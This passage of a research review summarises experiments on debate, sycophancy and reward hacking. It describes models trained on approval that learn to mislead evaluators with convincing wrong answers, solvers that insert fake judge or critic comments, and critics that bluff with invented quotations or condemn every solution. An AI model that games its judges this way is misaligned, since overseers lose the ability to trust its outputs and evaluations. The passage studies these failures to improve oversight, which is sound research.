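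People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant improvement. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a reliable change.

People who had read a debate were still not far above chance. The five experiments averaged about a hundred participants each, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The debate group had also started below chance. If its members had abandoned their beliefs and guessed, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone would be more than half of the observed improvement. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing could not have improved its score. The two groups finished nine points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

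In another experiment, people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%. They may have learned something general about the topic, but the result is also compatible with guessing.

Combining people's verdicts worked better than having them discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes among groups of individual verdicts, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the debate together were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The voting figures come from reanalysing verdicts given in the other experiments, so they don't show how a panel would behave if its members knew they would be voting.

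Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. Most of these models had probably already learned the relevant facts, so they had little to gain.

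The researchers also told AI judges to adopt true or false beliefs and let panels of them discuss the debates. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Wrong answers may have been more persuasive among identical judges, or the judges may have stuck more stubbornly to false beliefs they were told to hold than to true ones.

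## Experiments in which a model is trained to win approval

Training a model to win approval can change its answers as well as its arguments. Most of these experiments use one speaker with no opponent. Approval has often risen while accuracy stayed the same. The largest effects come from experiments in which the model was unlikely to find the right answer.

### Preferences for agreeable answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that AI assistants sometimes dropped correct answers when a user questioned them, and looked for a cause in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used these labels to predict people's choices. Matching the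 user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature shifted their choices by more than about 6%.

The researchers also tested 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. They compared answers that agreed with a mistaken user with answers that corrected the mistake. To make the agreeing answers convincing, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

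The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. This may be partly because it gives one-line replies low scores. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

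People, too, mostly preferred corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters were crowd workers judging replies to someone else, so the answers that agreed with the misconception weren't flattering them. They were also told not to look anything up. Some of them probably just found the false answer more convincing.

A model instructed to deceive wrote the agreeing answers in these tests, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce such answers. Sharma and colleagues therefore optimized ordinary answers against Claude 2's reward model. Choosing the answer rated best by the reward model, from up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the mistake about the poem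 and to adjust its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

Optimization also reduced sycophancy on the misconceptions, though less than it could have. When the reward model picked from 4,096 answers by the deceptive model, about 75% of its picks on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. A perfect selector would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

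*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so training for approval may not be the only cause.

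### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark.

Thirty-five experienced readers had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests on it.

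For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's choices on Chatbot Arena and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories. For programming, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' false-positive rate |
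|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from more convincing wrong answers. Evaluators spent about as much time on the new answers as on the old ones.

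Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the evidence the model invented was more believable. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of test an evaluator would write. In one case, the program it wrote after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program it wrote before training had passed 58.3% of those tests, but it was clearly organized, so its error was easy to find.

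Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers only. Accuracy then improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the models trained to win approval had learned to mislead people because of errors in the reward.

### What the model could have learned instead

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models were never given the stories. A model in this position can't get a higher reward by finding the right answer, so it can only learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up picking the same letter, A or B, about 98% of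 the time.

Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% when a newer model could reason before answering and both it and the reward model received enough of the story. With the newer model but short stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. The programming results may be more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

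Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that cutting long texts is common in training software. They had withheld the stories from one reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They still consider the deception unintended.

The evaluators approved far more wrong answers after training, and the critique doesn't undermine that finding. But for the story questions, the experiment mainly shows what happens when a model can win more approval only by arguing better.

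### A model that judges its own answers

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling those preferences, and see this as a reason to consider supervision by explicit rules or other models. But AI judges also make mistakes that a model can exploit. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models to satisfy an AI judge that had no answer key.

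The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training problem and then judged them itself. Training made its answers more like those it had accepted and less like those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou tested it on 1,319 new problems, using an answer key withheld from both the model and the judge. The share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%.

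In a smaller test with 128 problems, Zhou showed the model's wrong answers to the original judge, which had received no training. That judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before its training and 89% of those it gave afterwards, so the increase wasn't simply due to the judge becoming more lenient. The later wrong answers were shorter and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

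As a control, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding the model for winning the judge's approval.

### How large the gap can become

The size of the gap depends on accuracy and on two kinds of error by the judge. Let FPR be the false-positive rate, and FNR the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of the correct answers and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so

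pass rate = accuracy × (1 − FNR) + (1 − accuracy) × FPR.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR.

FPR can't be more than 1 and FNR can't be less than 0. Therefore

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy.

The table applies this to 1,000 problems. The judge's error rates after training come from one of Zhou's three runs, so the final pass rate is slightly lower than the average of 94%.

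| | Correct answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Pass rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 209 | 201 | 791 | 515 | 72% | 51 points |
| After training | 202 | 195 | 798 | 723 | 92% | 72 points |

After training, the judge accepted 90.6% of incorrect answers (FPR 0.906) and rejected 3.5% of correct ones (FNR 0.035). The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share that were correct is 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or about 0.72, out of a maximum of 0.798. Before training, 28% of the answers the judge accepted were correct. Afterwards only 21% were, barely more than the 20% of all answers that were correct, so the judge's approval had become almost useless as evidence that an answer was correct.

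The bound holds because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. It means that the pass rate can't be far above accuracy when the model is usually right. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it got about 84% of a similar set of problems right, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 9 points. But the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so a small gap doesn't mean that a judge is good at catching mistakes.

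### Other judges accepted the same mistakes

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if all three judges did, but it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. This was the lowest rate in three runs, which averaged 65%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% in the run shown. According to Zhou, all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks plausible enough will fool all three.

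When a three-judge panel's verdict was the training reward, the model still learned to satisfy all three judges, and the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring can learn to mislead stronger judges too.

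### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject any answer it was unsure about. The judge still accepted wrong answers at a rate of 0.719. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing that answer with the model's, and the rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout. This comparison used only 128 problems, so 0.012 is about one mistake. On the full set of 1,319, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the model's answers had about the same false-positive rate.

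A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't be higher than its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge's actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, which means the model's answers must have influenced the judge's own solutions.

The independent judge also supplied the rewards in three further training runs, where it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This training prevented the deception, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

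This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problems. Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length when it wrote its answers, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model, acting as an independent judge, solved about 93% of the problems. Scalable oversight deals with the opposite situation, in which the judge is less able than the speaker.

In a test with a weaker judge, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. Selecting the programs it rated highest raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that share and the share it passed grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. When it had to write its own solution before judging, the gap grew to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points.

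Zhou trained only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from school mathematics with reasoning suppressed. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose well above accuracy in only three of five runs, and the other two showed no inflation. Comparing answers is also much harder when the question calls for an essay instead of a number.

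### Winning customers, voters and followers

Salespeople and campaigners have to promote a particular product or candidate, so they can't switch to a conclusion that is easier to argue for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. They gave the models a real product description, candidate biography or news article for each message and instructed them to stay truthful.

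GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies and compared pairs of messages as each person. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the version shown here, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model, above 50% | Messages flagged as false or misleading |
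|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more popular and GPT-4o flagged more of its messages. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

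The paper's abstract makes the harms sound larger by giving relative increases. Its 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

Measuring such small changes requires a very accurate checker. For each of the three kinds of falsehood, GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 messages. But only ten of each 20 were free of falsehoods, too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. False alarms at that rate could account for much of what GPT-4o flagged in the sales pitches. GPT-4o may also have counted unsupported claims as false. In one of El and Zou's examples of misrepresentation, the model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone. The product description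 doesn't mention this, but it could be true.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, election disinformation did not change on average, but misleading sales claims still increased. Qwen's social media posts provide the strongest evidence, because the rate of flagged posts rose with both audiences, nearly tripling when members were described by biographies and increasing by 77% when they were described by demographic facts.

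Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing Llama's new product description over its old one in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that training on feedback from real users might cause less harm, because people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims.

### A weak judge, room for error and no opponent

In all of these experiments, the judges had trouble telling true claims from false ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes, the crowd workers couldn't look anything up, and Zhou's judge was swayed by the answer it was judging. In Zhou's experiments and those of Wen and colleagues, rewarding correct answers directly removed most of the harm, which is good evidence that the judges' mistakes had caused it.

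The speakers also had trouble finding the right answer. Zhou's model was wrong about 80% of the time, and Wen and colleagues' model usually couldn't see the part of the story it needed. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved once the model and the reward model could both read enough of the story. Approval training is therefore more likely to favour truth when the model can find the right answer and the judge can recognize it. Today's models get school mathematics right almost every time, so the risk of rewarding wrong answers should be greatest on problems near the limit of their ability.

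None of the speakers in these studies faced an opponent, so the studies did not test whether one would have helped. Experiments that train debaters often also train a lone speaker for comparison, which tests this more directly.

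## Experiments in which debaters are trained against a judge

Adding an opponent could make it safer to train a model for a judge's approval, because the opponent can point out mistakes that a lone speaker would learn to hide. But the opponent is also being trained, and it may learn to mislead the judge if that is easier than finding real mistakes. Opponents have usually helped in the experiments so far, although the strongest result depended on limiting how much the opponent could write.

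### Debaters with assigned answers

The first experiments assigned each debater an answer, so training could improve only the arguments. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and its reward was how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Training made the debaters more convincing, and keeping the best of several arguments made them even more so.

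In one version, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge by showing it the correct answers to the training questions. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained the same way but never shown any arguments stayed at about 67%. But stronger debaters did not clearly change any particular judge's accuracy. The gain therefore came from training the judge, which requires knowing the correct answers.

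Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so the researchers first made it less credulous by training it to imitate human judges' verdicts. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters.

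At each turn, a debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each. Training made the debater more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer. The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when copies of the trained debater debated each other than when copies of the starting version did. Since accuracy in such debates is 50% plus half the truth advantage, training widened the truth advantage by about 8 points.

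Arnesen and colleagues also trained a lone consultant. Training raised the rate at which the judge accepted the consultant's assigned answer from 36% to 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate. The consultant must therefore have become more convincing by about the same amount whether its answer was right or wrong.

To find out why debate did better, the researchers also showed the judge arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. The table gives average accuracy over all stages of training.

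| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then compared | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points separating debate from consultancy came from the judge reading a case for both answers. The chance to reply can account for at most the other two, and the judge did just as well when each side gave only one speech.

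Having an opponent during training changed what the speakers wrote. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while trained consultants tended to quote less and repeated nearly all their quotations in their second speech. An untrained judge, GPT-4o, agreed closely with the original judge about which debaters were more convincing (correlation 0.98) but much less closely about the consultants (0.51), probably because the consultants had learned tricks that worked on the original judge in particular.

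### Instructions that evolve by winning debates

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) optimized the instructions a model debated with and left the model itself unchanged. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using these instructions argued over questions about QuALITY stories, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of the instructions, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. In one condition, an instruction's rating depended on how often it won debates. In the other, two instructions shared a rating that depended on how often they led the judge to the correct answer.

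The paper reports that optimizing for persuasion generalized better than optimizing for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. With a 7-billion-parameter model and only three training questions, the judge's accuracy was 11.7 points lower on new questions than on the training questions when the instructions were evolved for truth, and 2.3 points higher when they were evolved for persuasion.

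This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Selecting for correct answers to three questions favours instructions that happen to suit those three, which inflates accuracy on the training questions. Selecting for wins ignores the answer key, so it can't inflate accuracy in this way, and its gap would probably be close to zero even if the debaters had learned nothing useful. With 100 training questions, neither condition had a gap larger than 3 points.

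Optimizing for persuasion often matched or beat optimizing for truth in accuracy on new questions, although it used no correct answers. In one run, instructions with higher persuasion ratings also tended to produce higher judge accuracy, with a correlation of 0.89. Including a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept inept for comparison probably strengthened that correlation. Deceptive instructions also did well, and in another run they overtook the rational ones in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimizing for persuasion alone.

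### Choosing solutions with and without a critic

Developers mostly want a model that gives good answers, so a more direct test lets the speaker choose its own answer and measures how often it is right. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, did this using best-of-N as a cheaper substitute for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker open model then judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers could use these verdicts to calculate which solutions would win under different amounts of selection on either side. This cost about $500 per problem, so the main results cover only 28 problems.

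On ten programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, the same selection raised accuracy. On formal proofs, a critic also reduced the harm from selection. On grid puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

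Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques helped almost no more than using an ordinary critique. In a follow-up analysis, posted later as a comment on the post, extra critiques were much more useful when the judge's scores were averaged over them. The experiment used so few problems that it could have missed a modest benefit from a more persuasive critic.

One example shows how a critique can be persuasive and partly wrong. A program had to compute the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre, but it used a wrong formula. One critique did not identify a case where the formula fails, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another used the smallest network with two arms, for which the formula gives 6. It incorrectly stated that the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

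The right answer is 5, because the walker's first step takes it to one end and reaching the other end takes four more steps on average. So the second critique was correct that the formula fails here, but the calculation that convinced the judge was also wrong.

### Reinforcement learning with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic still helps when many steps of reinforcement learning change the model itself. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

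One model played both the solver and the critic, with different instructions for each role. The solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. Both the solver and the critic could reason privately before writing.

The researchers asked the judge for eight verdicts on each exchange. If r is the share in the solver's favour, then

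solver's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r.

If six of eight verdicts favour the solver, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game, so the critic earns nothing by helping the judge accept a correct solution. There was also a penalty for exceeding the word limit.

To measure how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

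MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number of correct solutions that it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions that it accepts, and TN is the number of wrong solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

An invented example shows why they preferred the MCC to accuracy. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.61. If the solver then learns to exploit the judge, the judge might accept 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is still 72%, because most of the solutions are correct, but the MCC falls to 0.20. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions.

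When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The solver's accuracy rose at first and then declined. The solver had learned to declare problems flawed, use authoritative language and write comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

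With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same tricks, although it still skipped steps. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near the peak. Training directly on correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6),

or about 45%, of what the solver lost by training on the judge's approval instead of the correct answers.

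The two-point difference is less certain than the paper's figures suggest. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had only three runs without a critic and four with one, and the runs with a critic differed slightly in their settings.

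The lasting accuracy matters more in practice. The researchers located each peak by checking the solver's answers against the answer key. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training, and could easily end up with a solver whose accuracy had already declined.

Slower training may explain some of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate and used only about half of the training examples to train the solver, which could have delayed reward hacking as well as learning. But slower training probably isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other, neither improved consistently after about 40% of the run, yet the solver's accuracy held up.

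Two changes that didn't involve a critic made the results worse. When the researchers rewarded whichever of two solutions the judge preferred, reward hacking began sooner. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### What the players learned

Skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. Models rewarded for correct answers earned much more reward on the training problems than on new ones, and this gap was much smaller for models rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Reedi and colleagues treated a small gap between training and test questions as a sign of better reasoning, but it can also mean that a model has learned a general way to fool the judge.

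The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but the rewards trained it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without a critic. The researchers call this a mild test, because misbehaviour learned in training may be harder to remove than misbehaviour a model has only been told to perform.

Training overrode good instructions just as easily. The critic's usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It had learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped, which convinced the judge, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way.

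### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit can also prevent the critic from explaining it.

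They also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before its verdict and had to answer in under fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, which the judge easily accepted. Even so, the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy held up better than with no critic. Both held up better still when the solver could reply, and the solver's accuracy then nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and a critic. Letting the solver reply made no difference with the normal judge.

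Extra debate therefore helped the weaker judge most. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate between untrained speakers helps only judges above a certain level of ability. The two results are compatible if even the weakened Gemini judge was above that level.

In another test, the critic learned to recognize the truth more easily than to persuade the judge of it. The researchers fixed the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for stating whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge tended to keep its first assessment.

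It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, but in Gould and colleagues' experiment an ordinary critic provided nearly all the benefit. The results may differ because best-of-N optimizes each problem separately, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a trick on one problem and teach the solver to use it on all the others, even if a fixed critic never learns to expose it. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect tricks that spread this way.

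### Better solutions from a misled judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), a critic learned to exploit the judge, but the solver still became more accurate. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The debates were about competition mathematics problems, and the solver again chose its own answer. In the longer of two debate formats, the solver wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, the solver replied, and the critic responded once more.

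In both formats, the solver's final accuracy on new problems was between that of a solver trained on the judge's approval alone and that of one trained on correct answers. In the longer format, however, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver at first, then argued against the solution in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

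The solver could keep improving because its training depended on the difference between the scores of right and wrong solutions. The researchers had it attempt each problem eight times and rewarded the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. A critic that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change which attempts are above average. The invented figures below assume that 80% of the solutions are correct.

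| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% |
| Harsh towards every solution | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% |
| Wins almost every time | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 21% |

Between the first two rows, the judge becomes far less accurate, but the solver's incentive to give correct solutions stays the same. In the last row, that incentive almost disappears. Something similar may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits, where the critic won nearly every time. A critic can therefore exploit the judge to some extent without weakening this incentive, but past some point the judge's verdicts no longer depend on the solution.

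The evidence for improvement is preliminary. Wells and colleagues ran each training method only once, and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for a lone solver. When they used Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge, it could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and debate had no clear advantage over training a lone solver. The critic still made this judge reject more correct solutions over time, though more slowly.

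### Why the judge held up in one experiment

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems it was given, and the solutions were also easy to judge. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting each response to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, including any reasoning. The model that Kenton and colleagues used had more to learn about both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

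This may be part of the explanation. If nearly all the solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find and can win mainly by inventing some. But about three quarters of the solutions in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were correct by the end, so their critic also mostly attacked correct solutions. Their runs without word limits had the same kind of failure, despite harder problems and more capable models.

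Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, under which the critic always gains when the judge rejects a solution, has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. The same rules applied in the main debates of Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the judge remained reliable. Their critic, however, had a single turn of at most 150 words and faced a stronger judge than Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers removed the word limit or weakened the judge, the critic exploited the judge more. The rules therefore seem to give the critic an incentive to mislead the judge, while the word limit and the judge's ability determine how far it succeeds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate each factor's contribution.

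Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would solve the problem or only lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

How much the critic's honesty matters depends partly on which parts of the debate developers use after training. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side as strongly as possible, whatever the truth is. On this view, it is acceptable for the critic to lie as long as its attacks lead the solver to give correct answers.

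But the solver and the critic are the same model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton value debate mainly as a way to avoid rewarding bad behaviour in training, because rewarding it might make a model behave badly in general. The same concern applies to a critic that earns rewards by inventing quotations, since the deployed model was also trained as the critic. Training two separate models would avoid this but take twice as much memory.

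## Experiments on persuading people of true and false claims

People usually consult one AI system, with no second system arguing the other side. Several research teams have measured the truth advantage in this situation by randomly assigning the speaker to argue for a true or a false claim. The advantage they found depends largely on what people believed before the conversation and how firmly they believed it.

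### A quiz with paid persuaders

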